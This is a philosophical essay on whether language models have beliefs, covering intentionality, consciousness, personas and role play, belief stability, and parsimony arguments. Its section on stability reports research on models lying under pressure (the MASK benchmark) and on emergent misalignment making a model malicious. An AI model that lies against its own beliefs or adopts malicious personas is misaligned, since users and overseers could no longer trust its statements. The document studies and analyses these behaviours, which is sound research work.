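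Ambiguous words provide the clearest support for the first premise. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone around her can see what it is and takes her to mean the cricket bat, yet what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language, since any string of letters could have meant something else. On their account, speakers need only an implicit intention, meaning that a thought with the relevant content explains why they produced those words. They don't have to think about conventions.

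The second premise is much less secure. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector whether the text is about cricket or caves, but that is true only of the initial vector, before attention adjusts it to the context. They also point out that tokens often don't match units of meaning. Speech doesn't reach a child neatly divided into words either, and she learns to divide it. They further claim that a transformer, which could equally have learned from protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, cannot identify which kind of data it is processing, but the cells of the human cortex also receive inputs without labels.

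Given how Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions, the second premise depends on whether anything in a model has the right content and causes its output. The experiment that changed Claude's answer by replacing its Texas features seems to show such a cause. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the features carry information about tokens, not about Texas. Whether they are right depends on which theory of content is correct, and an argument about intentions can't settle that.

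Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen dispute the first premise, arguing that speakers can borrow meaning from their community by deference. In an example based on theirs, Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Perhaps a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it acquired the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he no longer uses it to refer to the emperor.

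The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the chain of reference, not that every link needs one. Jessica Pepp holds that mechanical repetition can be enough to preserve reference. Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design can replace the intention, since engineers build it to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also do without deference. They say that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system has stored under that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model may have learned "Muhammad" mostly from texts about a famous boxer, so the name would refer to the boxer even when the model tells a different Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to using one causal source for every occurrence of a name, but a more flexible theory could let the conversation determine which Muhammad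 is relevant.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves meaning, while a model responds only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with quite different meanings. A model trained on their texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. But this doesn't prove that the model's words are meaningless. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where a different liquid fills the rivers and people call it "water". A person there could be internally just like someone on Earth and still mean something different by the word. Most philosophers who accept Putnam's story conclude that meaning depends partly on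 surroundings, not that neither person means anything.

The view that language models only copy meaning from earlier text, as a photocopier does, has trouble explaining new names. If a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names one part of it, the name's reference can't have come from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model may intend to name something if ascribing beliefs and intentions to it is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. But meaning then depends on the model's attitudes, so we can't use the meaning of its outputs to establish that it has attitudes.

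Inferential-role theorists have a simpler reply for at least some words. Perhaps a model means *and* by "and" if it moves from "A and B" to "A", and from "A" and "B" to "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern, turning its output on only when both inputs are on, without thinking about conjunction. The pattern expresses *and* only if A and B are already propositions. This objection works against any attempt to build meaning from the rules for one word, but an inferential-role theorist would appeal to the whole network of connections between words, which a switch lacks.

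People learn a lot from chatbots' outputs, which may seem odd if those outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to look like an English sentence. But a chatbot's answers are very often relevant and true, which an ant's trails almost never would be. Something has to explain that success, and it will be a better candidate for content than anything in the ant.

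### Consciousness as a separate condition

Grounding a system's words is different from making it conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, while a robot might have a dog's level of consciousness, along with desires and beliefs, and understand no language. Searle came to connect understanding and consciousness closely. By 2010 he described the Chinese room as proof that a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality", which goes beyond what the original argument directly supports.

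The connection appears in his answer to critics who said that the characters in the room do mean something, because they are Chinese. Searle agreed, but said that their intentionality was derived from people who read and write Chinese. What a mind needs is original intentionality, which he calls intrinsic, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he openly identifies it with conscious intentionality. This gives a new argument against belief in machines:

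1. Only a system whose states have original intentionality can believe anything.
2. Only a conscious system has states with original intentionality.
3. No existing computer is conscious.
4. So no existing computer believes anything.

The second premise has some appeal because when a woman consciously thinks about her lunch, it seems plain to her that her thought is about lunch, and nobody else has to interpret it. But this shows at most that conscious thoughts have original intentionality, not that unconscious states lack it. On a teleological theory, the frog's state is about flies because of the frog's evolutionary history, whether or not frogs are conscious or anyone interprets them. To defend the second premise, Searle has to show that such theories leave something out. The Chinese room doesn't show that, because the man in it is conscious throughout.

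Schwitzgebel gives consciousness a different role by counting dispositions to feel, as well as dispositions to act, as part of belief. Believing that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, includes being disposed to feel revolted at the sight of them and to refuse to wear them. Suppose someone avoids and criticises them in all the right ways, but feels secret delight whenever she sees a pair, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Most people would hesitate to say she finds them hideous. People seem to disagree more about a being that behaves normally but has no experiences at all. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be at best an in-between case, because it has one important part of the pattern of dispositions and lacks another. Searle would say it has no beliefs.

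Schwitzgebel designed the term belief* for such beings. It means belief without any commitment to experience. A robot could be a perfect example of a believer* but only a borderline case of a believer. Belief* would be enough for many purposes. A hospital that wants to know where its nursing robot will look for the pills doesn't need to know whether the robot feels anything when they are missing. But a woman who wants to know what a friend secretly thinks of her new boyfriend is asking partly about the friend's experience, which belief* leaves out.

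One objection to requiring consciousness for belief is that most beliefs aren't conscious at any given time. A sleeping man still believes that his daughter's name is Ruth. Some beliefs also seem hard to bring to consciousness even when a person is awake. Another man may sincerely say that he trusts his brother's driving, yet grip the seat at every corner and always find a reason to take his own car. The best explanation may be that he believes his brother drives badly but won't admit it to himself. If beliefs like these can guide what people do without any conscious experience, it isn't clear why a machine's beliefs would need it.

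This reply refutes the claim that every belief must be conscious, but hardly anyone holds that view. Schwitzgebel requires only that a believer be disposed to have certain experiences. The sleeper is, since he would feel surprised if he woke up and heard his wife call their daughter Joan. Searle argued in the 1990s that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. The man in the car, for example, might come to recognise his opinion of his brother if a candid friend helped him. On both views, having a dormant or unconscious belief requires being capable of consciousness, and a machine might never be.

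The reply does challenge Searle to explain what the capacity for consciousness adds. The nervous passenger's belief already makes him grip the seat and take his own car, and would do so even if he never became aware of it. A functionalist will say that these effects make it a belief about his brother's driving. Searle will say that a state with the same effects in a machine that could never be conscious would not be about anything. The examples of sleepers and passengers can't settle the disagreement, because all these people are conscious at other times.

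Anyone who accepts either form of the condition must therefore find out whether a machine is conscious before deciding whether it fully believes anything. Schwitzgebel points out that this will be difficult, because some researchers hold biological views on which no familiar kind of AI system could be conscious, and the available tests depend on assumptions that opponents can reasonably reject.

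## Which part of an AI system would be the believer

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to play a convinced flat-earther and then asks what shape the Earth is. The chatbot says that the Earth is flat and that the horizon looks level because it is. If something here has a belief about the Earth's shape, there are at least four candidates.

- The trained network. Its weights are the same before, during and after the game, and at the same moment they may be serving thousands of other conversations, in nearly all of which the answer would be "round". If the network believes anything about the Earth's shape, it presumably believes that.
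- The conversation, meaning the network as it processes this one exchange. It has produced the sentence "The Earth is flat", but it has also taken in the instruction to pretend. What it believes depends on what it would do once the pretence no longer mattered, for instance if the user dropped the game and asked which way a plane flies from Santiago to Sydney.
- The character. The flat-earther believes that the Earth is flat, at least in the sense in which Sherlock Holmes believes that Moriarty is dangerous.
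- The larger system, which includes saved notes and tools. It might record that this user enjoys flat-earth games, which would leave its view of the Earth alone. But if it recorded "the Earth is flat" and used the note a week later to plan a shipping route, it might have a belief that outlasted the conversation.

### Role play

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, instead of crediting it with a human-like mind. Shanahan had already warned that chatbots can give people the illusion of being with a thinking creature. On the role-play view, the network can produce a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist to suit the text. Taken strictly, this view implies that if the network plays a flat-earther, the character believes the Earth is flat only within the fiction, and nothing outside the fiction believes the Earth is round.

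It is hard to accept that the helpful assistant is just one more role. An actor who plays a flat-earther has his own opinion about the Earth's shape, but if the assistant is also a role, "round" and "flat" are both only lines in a script, and we would expect to find no deep difference between them inside the network.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a difference. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. When a prompt described the character, the model always identified itself as that character, but truth probes showed little change in how the network represented the character's false beliefs. Training the model on 300 answers in character made the performance more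 convincing but moved the false claims by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When the researchers said that many experts disagreed, the trained model maintained its claim 14% of the time.

Other kinds of training changed the model more. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained it on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, the claims moved by 0.12 and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, was in false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model malicious in general. There is therefore a measurable difference between a model that merely recites a role and one that has changed more thoroughly, and the idea of role play alone doesn't account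 for it.

Another experiment complicates this. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed to Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. They had trained a probe to recognise factual answers even when a user had told the model to answer everything backwards. By the end of the conversation, the probe classed factual answers to questions like "Do you experience qualia?" as non-factual, and non-factual answers as factual. Its readings for basic science questions hardly changed. In a script where two copies of a model argued for and against their being conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

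Shanahan is one of the researchers on this study, and Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flipping as role play rather than a change in the model's beliefs. This makes sense for the two-sided argument, since nobody changes their mind with every line of a debate. But it also means that a probe may track what is true *for the current speaker*, which makes its readings weaker evidence about what the network itself believes. The Earth's shape is basic science, and answers about basic science did not flip in these conversations, but in the flat-earth game it would also be the topic, and answers about the topic did flip. The effect was much weaker after a story that was plainly fiction, so an open instruction to pretend may leave "round" in place, though this would need to be tested.

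### Conversations and threads

Simon, a commenter on the pauldfr Substack, suspects that talk of role play comes from looking for one set of beliefs for the whole network, when each conversation may have its own. Chalmers also locates the quasi-believer in the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports his three reasons for rejecting the network. It is an abstract mathematical function that might never run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent outlook. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message and a data centre in Texas the next, while each machine handles many unrelated conversations at once.

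Chalmers therefore considers the "virtual instance", which is the network as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and update the cart, but it is still a real thing that keeps the shopper's items until she pays. A company may also switch networks partway through a conversation, for instance by sending a hard question to a slower reasoning model. Chalmers prefers to say that the user is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread: a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

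Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in the computation behind a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation with the next, so the apparent conversation partner is a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier tokens).

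The number of links matters less than what they carry. Before Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", it was already representing "rabbit", and that plan was nowhere in the transcript. This answers Birch, but it raises a problem for Chalmers's threads. If a different network had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had to reread the text and form its own plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation has two minds in succession. The objection is strongest for states that were never written down. But if the user has mentioned that her flight is on Tuesday, the new network can read that in the transcript, and it seems harmless to say that the thread still believes it.

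In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism. They look for the entities whose behaviour we can predict well from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Single conversations mostly pass this test, while whole networks fail it. They think that a conversation typically wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. On this view, the flat-earth conversation believes that the Earth is round and calls it flat because the user asked it to. It should go back to describing a round Earth as soon as someone sincerely asks about the flight to Sydney.

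This works well for the flat-earther, because the user asked for him, but less well for the character Chalmers calls Aura. People write to Chalmers to say that, after long conversations with a chatbot, they have met a conscious being with remarkable abilities. Users can bring out such a character without telling the model to play one, so neither the assistant's usual aims nor an explicit goal in the prompt predicts it.

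### Characters that recur

Beckmann and Butlin think that characters like Aura may mark the boundaries of minds. They use "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that recurs across contexts and that we can interpret as a character with its own beliefs and values. Some of the evidence for personas comes from Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and compared the resulting internal activity. In Gemma 2 27B, just four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the main dimension was how far the model had moved from its default assistant character.

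Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had drifted into a character called Aura and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. Then, without changing the transcript, they shifted the stored activity for the model's earlier turns towards the assistant, and it called itself a "language model" every time. The character had persisted at least partly because the network was using its own past states.

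They describe two ways a persona could be a mind. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in the network that produces the persona, so every appearance of Aura belongs to the same mind. On this view, a user who lost her account and later got the same model to produce Aura again would have found her old companion. The flat-earther has no mind of his own on either view, because he is probably a shallow role, like Sturgeon's Darwin. The believer would be the assistant playing him, and it would believe that the Earth is round.

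Memory is a challenge for the instance-persona view. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his skull, but he remembered his earlier life, and people generally think he was the same man. Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant had taken in before the change. It is odd for a new mind to begin with somebody else's memories, and simpler to say that one mind changed its character.

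The model-persona view has the opposite problem, because separate appearances of Aura share no memories. If one user tells Aura that an election has been cancelled and another tells it that the election went ahead, then on this view a single mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, but a person can usually compare what she thinks now with what she thought last week. The view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, and there is little evidence that they do. Beckmann and Butlin offer only three candidates: the assistant, an "evil" persona and Aura.

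A system with saved notes would solve the memory problem, since what it learned in one conversation could guide it in the next. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with Alzheimer's disease who always relies on his notebook believes what is written there, even before he looks it up. An agent that consults its notes as reliably could have lasting beliefs in the same way. One objection is that a file any network could open is more like the book on molluscs than like Kai's memory. Whether this objection is fair depends on how the agent uses the file. If the agent checks new information against its notes, corrects them and acts on them without being told to, the notes do much of what Kai's memory does for him.

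### Why a belief has to be fairly stable

All of these proposals require the believer to behave coherently, and Chalmers includes coherence and persistence among his conditions for a candidate. Coherence matters because a belief has more than one effect. If a woman believes that the bridge is closed, her belief explains why she leaves early, takes the ferry and warns her brother. If she only ever *said* that it was closed, and only when asked in certain words, there would be little reason to credit her with the belief.

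A belief should survive changes that have no bearing on whether it is true, such as a new wording or an irritated questioner. It can still be brief, as when a man believes for two seconds that there is a spider on his neck, and it should respond to good evidence. This makes stability hard to test, because a model that changes its answer after an argument may be responding to pressure or to a good reason.

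Stability also differs from credence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared claims that a model rated equally probable. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, the model's position shifted more under repeated challenge on the claims with lower stability scores. The 12 models tested were fairly small. Their median stability score was 0.88 for claims about where cities are and 0.71 for claims about what medicines are for.

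### Asking again and asking under pressure

Strong models now usually give the same answer when a question is simply reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading model families gave the same moral verdict on 90 to 100% of pairs of differently worded scenarios, but there were only ten pairs, so the true rates could be much lower. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) combined rewording with arguments against the model's answer and found only moderate agreement. One of its four models, Nemotron 3 Super 120B, yielded at least partly in 24 to 56% of comparisons, depending on the stages of the challenge, and completely in only 3 to 18%.

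Unfamiliar material can also make a model's judgments less stable. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how 21 models responded to changes in what they were asked to assume. Claims from familiar fiction were generally less disruptive than invented claims that could not have appeared in the models' training data. The invented claims often led models to retract more than half of what they had previously accepted.

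Long conversations can have large effects too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's political answers shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. Some of this may be what we would call persuasion in a person. These shifts are also a reason to treat the conversation, rather than the network, as the believer, because a shift in one conversation doesn't affect the others. Smolin and Wilder's finding that opinions form while a model reasons also supports this view.

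*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tried to argue models out of claims that seemed basic to them. Every model it tested in autumn 2025 gave way. Newer models often spotted the manipulation, gave reasons for rejecting it, and chose to fail the task rather than abandon the claim. They resisted social pressure better, but still yielded to some arguments about knowledge and about the discussion itself. Since models are becoming more stable, sceptics who rely on how easily older ones gave way need newer evidence.

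When a model changes its answer under pressure, it may have changed its mind, or it may be saying something it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to distinguish the two cases. Each of the test's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

1. The researchers give the model a reason to misstate the fact. They might, for example, ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would prefer a different figure.
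2. They ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits the model to.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief".
5. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie.

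This separates honesty from accuracy, since a model that sincerely gives the wrong poverty rate has not lied. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include requests for invented statistics and chances to defend an earlier falsehood. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role play, so our flat-earther would not count as a liar.

The models tested in March 2025 have since been replaced. Their rates of lying ranged from 27% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The test's design matters more for the question of belief than the scores do. A model can contradict its neutral answer and still have a belief, like the Muscovite who keeps quiet about the purges, and Ren and colleagues put cases where there seems to be no belief in a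 separate category.

However, the test assumes that the same believer gives both answers. If every conversation is a separate believer, the pressured statement and the neutral answers may come from different believers, and a mismatch between them wouldn't prove that either had lied. Ren and colleagues reduce this worry by keeping supposed new evidence out of the pressure prompts, so a believer in the pressured conversation has no good reason to believe something different about the fact. They also found that models' own reports tended to confirm that the models had lied.

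### The robustness argument

Critics often use unstable answers to argue that models lack mental states altogether. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this reasoning to that of a tutor who begins to suspect that her pupil has memorised her questions, because he does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's.

1. If a model has some cognitive capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
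2. The model fails at some task of that kind.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion is only that we should be less confident, and how much less depends on what else could explain the failure. The model may have the competence while something interferes with its performance, as tiredness might with a person. Language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The software may split that word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues say that this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. This reply is good when somebody can identify the interference, but otherwise a defender could use it to excuse any failure.

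People also make systematic mistakes and still have minds. After studying a list with "bed", "rest" and "dream" on it, many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't there. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave it even when the riddle stated that his mother had just died. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's stated probabilities often conflict with their choices. So belief can't require perfect coherence. But someone who falls for the Moses question can usually see the mistake when a friend points it out, and goes on to talk sensibly about Noah. The comparison with people supports the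 view that a model has beliefs only if the model can also recognize its mistakes and still reason sensibly about the subject.

It is also unclear how closely a state must resemble a human belief to count as one. People tend to feel bad when evidence contradicts what they think, and on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's detailed account of belief, a system without that discomfort might have no beliefs. On a very undemanding account, a chess program has beliefs. A critic who finds a difference between models and people therefore still has to argue that it concerns something essential to belief. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a model might have a leaner kind of belief than ours, which is still a real mental state. This is plausible if the state functions in some of the ways a belief does, but the claim would be empty if "leaner" just meant that no failure by the model could count against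 it.

Some failures should still count as evidence against a particular belief. Suppose a model that isn't playing a role answers that a bridge can bear 20 tonnes when an engineer asks and 12 when a driver asks, although it understands both questions and has the same information each time. Then it has no settled belief about the bridge. The same is true if it drops its figure whenever anyone questions it and then defends the new one just as readily, or if it always states the same figure but never uses it when planning a lorry's route. A model might fail in these ways about bridges but not about Paris. Such failures would suggest that it had no beliefs at all only if they turned up on almost every subject.

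How much a failure counts against belief also depends on the candidate believer. If the engineer and the driver are in different conversations, the conflict is evidence against the network being the believer, but each conversation may still be consistent. If both answers come in one conversation, someone who takes the persona to be the believer can say that it changed in between, but needs evidence, such as a shift in the internal activity that goes with the persona. Otherwise she could explain away any contradictory answers by assigning each one to a new believer, and a believer that exists for a single answer lacks the stability that made it useful to talk about belief.

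## When parsimony is evidence for a theory of mind

When a chatbot gives contradictory answers, one theory might assign each answer to a new believer, while another attributes a single outlook to the whole conversation. The first theory posits far more believers, and many philosophers would count that against it. They accept parsimony, or Ockham's razor, the rule that a theory is better if it posits less, other things equal. Materialists have relied on this rule for decades in arguments about the mind. Whether it gives them a reason to think their theory is true, and not just simpler, depends on what the theory posits less of and why that should matter.

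### What a theory can have less of

Suppose cheese disappears from a larder every night. One theory is that four mice take it, each with its own appetite. Another is that a single goblin takes it. We can compare the two theories in at least four ways.

- **Individual things.** The goblin theory posits one thief and the mouse theory posits four.
- **Kinds of thing.** Everyone already accepts that there are mice, so the mouse theory adds no new kind of thing, while the goblin theory adds one.
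- **Free parameters.** These are numbers that a theory leaves open, so that people can adjust them to fit the data. The mouse theory has four appetites to adjust and the goblin theory has one.
- **Length of description.** "A goblin takes it" is about as short as "four mice take it". But anyone who has never heard of goblins will need a description of one as well, which makes the goblin theory much longer. Dennett relied on this kind of simplicity in *Real Patterns*.

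So the goblin theory is simpler if we count things or parameters, and the mouse theory is simpler if we count kinds. Most people prefer the mouse theory, partly because there is plenty of other evidence for mice. Many philosophers would add that adding a new kind of thing to a theory counts against it more than adding a few extra things of a familiar kind.

David Lewis thought that parsimony concerns only how many kinds of things a theory posits, not how many things of each kind. This suited his belief that countless other possible worlds exist and are as real as ours, because he said they are the same kind of thing as our world. He also said that accepting them reduces the number of notions philosophers must treat as basic. Brenner points out in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* that it isn't at all clear how to weigh having fewer basic notions against having more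 worlds.

Some metaphysicians, including Ross Cameron and Theodore Sider, would count only fundamental things when judging how parsimonious a theory is. If a theory says that neurons make up a mind, the neurons would then count against it but the mind would not. *Do Not Revise Ockham's Razor without Necessity* (Baron and a co-author, 2018) argues against this change to the rule. The change would matter for machines because hardly anyone thinks that a computer's beliefs, if it has any, are fundamental, so positing them would not make a theory less parsimonious.

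People also draw two different conclusions from parsimony when the evidence doesn't favour either a thing's existence or its non-existence. Some suspend judgement, while others conclude that the thing doesn't exist. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober calls these the razor of silence and the razor of denial. He thinks the razor of silence is easy to justify, because "Y and X" can never be more probable than "Y" alone.

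Joel Velasco (2018), in a review of Sober's *Ockham's Razors*, objects that this doesn't show that anyone should suspend judgement about X. In a huge fair lottery, his evidence doesn't favour any ticket over another, yet he should believe that his own will lose. This is a good objection. Someone with no evidence about whether a chatbot has beliefs can't tell from the razor alone whether to deny that it does or to suspend judgement.

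### Why simpler theories can be better supported

The likelihood of a theory is the probability it gives to what people actually observe. Suppose a woman draws a ticket from a closed box. According to one theory, the box holds two tickets, numbered 1 and 2. According to the other, it holds ten, numbered 1 to 10. She draws number 2. The probability of this was 1/2 if the box held two tickets and 1/10 if it held ten, so the draw favours the two-ticket theory by 5 to 1. Bayes' theorem shows how this changes the probabilities of the theories:

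P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | C)]

Here S is the simpler theory, C is the more complex one and E is the evidence. If the two theories were equally probable before the draw, the two-ticket theory is now five times as probable as its rival, so its probability is 5/6. Drawing number 7 would have refuted it. A success supports it more strongly because it allows fewer outcomes.

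Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, considers this the most promising account of why parsimony works in science. Suppose a scientist has measured three points on a graph. A parabola, y = A + Bx + Cx², can pass as close as she likes to any three points with different values of x. A straight line, y = A + Bx, can't do this for most sets of three points, so if her points do lie on a line, they strongly support it. Extra things in a theory often act like extra parameters. Urbain Le Verrier posited one new planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and could adjust its mass and its orbit. With 83 new planets, he could have made 166 such adjustments and explained almost any irregularity.

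On this account, simplicity doesn't make a theory more probable before the evidence comes in, and it gives the theory no advantage afterward if its rival allows the same range of outcomes.

A theory can also gain support by explaining several events with one cause. In Huemer's example, a woman's lamp and computer go off at the same moment. Either there has been a power cut, or the bulb has burnt out and the computer has happened to crash. Suppose that in any minute the chance of a power cut is 1 in 100,000, the chance of the bulb burning out is 1 in 500,000, and the chance of the computer crashing is 1 in 10,000. If the bulb and the computer fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same minute is 1 in 5 billion, so the power cut is 50,000 times as probable.

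Huemer then changes the example so that the woman leaves both devices on, goes away for six months, and finds them both off when she gets home. If the power is out for about two hours in a typical six months, the chance that it is out just as she walks in is about 1 in 2,200. But if the bulb had a 1 in 2 chance of failing during the six months and the computer a 1 in 5 chance, the chance that both failed is 1 in 10. Two separate failures are now over 200 times as probable as a power cut. The power cut is still the simpler explanation, but that no longer seems relevant, and we just ask which explanation is more probable.

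Extra parameters can also make a model predict badly. Any set of data contains some noise, meaning variation that won't recur in the same form. A model with enough adjustable numbers will fit the noise as well as the pattern, and will then do worse on new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to allow for this in 1973, now known as the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

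Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability that the model gives to the data when its parameters have their best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. Suppose two models predict whether a man will take his umbrella. One has 12 parameters, covering things such as the forecast, the day of the week and his mood, and its ln L is −100. It scores 2 × 12 + 200 = 224. The other has four parameters and fits slightly less well (ln L = −104), but it scores 2 × 4 + 208 = 216, which is better. If the simpler model's ln L were −115, it would score 8 + 230 = 238, which is worse than 224.

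AIC favors the larger model only if its extra parameters raise ln L by an average of more than 1 each. The larger model has eight extra parameters, so they must raise ln L by more than 8 in total. They raise it by only 4 in the first comparison but by 15 in the second. AIC therefore gives a rule for trading simplicity against fit, which many people suppose is a matter of taste. However, the score estimates how well a model will predict new data, not how likely the model is to be true. A model that leaves out the man's mood may predict better even if his mood affects what he does.

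None of these justifications makes parsimony valuable in itself. According to Velasco, Sober concludes that parsimony is valuable only when it serves a more basic aim, such as making a theory more probable or its predictions more accurate. Sober also thinks that it does this for some problems and not for others.

### Smart's argument about sensations

The best-known parsimony argument in the philosophy of mind concerns sensations. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) considers a man who reports a yellowish-orange after-image. Smart argues that this experience is a brain process in the same sense that lightning is an electric discharge. The man need not mean this by his report, just as someone can talk about lightning without knowing anything about electricity.

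The rival view is dualism, which holds that experiences are something over and above the physical. Smart rejects it mainly because of Ockham's razor. He thought science was well on its way to explaining everything about living things in physical terms, and he found it "frankly unbelievable" that sensations should be the one exception. If they were, special laws would have to connect them with the brain. The philosopher Herbert Feigl called such sensations "nomological danglers", because they would hang loose from the network of physical laws. Smart expected any new basic laws to be about simple things, such as particles. A law connecting an arrangement of billions of neurons with a patch of orange would be unlike anything known to science.

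Smart admits that no experiment could decide between dualism and his own view, at least if the dualist holds that brain processes cause sensations and that sensations cause nothing. He compares this kind of dualism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the Earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could count against Gosse's theory either, but no scientist would take it seriously, because it leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained. Smart concludes that if dualism and his own view fit the facts equally well, and no philosophical argument forces us to be dualists, parsimony decides "overwhelmingly" in favor of his view.

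The comparison with Gosse is less helpful than it looks, because his theory fails for reasons of probability and Smart hasn't shown that dualism has the same fault. A world that simply began in 4004 BC could have begun with fossils in any order, or with none, whereas evolution leads us to expect something like the order that geologists find. Gosse can make his theory fit the evidence by including the actual fossils in it, but it is then only one of a vast number of similar theories about how the world might have started, so it was very improbable before anyone looked at a fossil.

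In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Polger looks back at Smart's argument after fifty years. Only a minority of philosophers still accept that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes. But many agree with Smart that theories of the mind don't make competing predictions, and that we should judge them partly by their simplicity.

### Doubts about what the identity saves

Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim questioned Smart's argument in 1967. A dualist can accept that each kind of sensation always occurs with a particular kind of brain process. She then expects the same observations as Smart, and it isn't clear how much simpler his theory is. His theory has one event where hers has two, but a pain still seems to have a feature, its painfulness, that doesn't appear in any description of neurons. If that feature isn't physical, his theory has fewer events than hers but just as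 many kinds of property.

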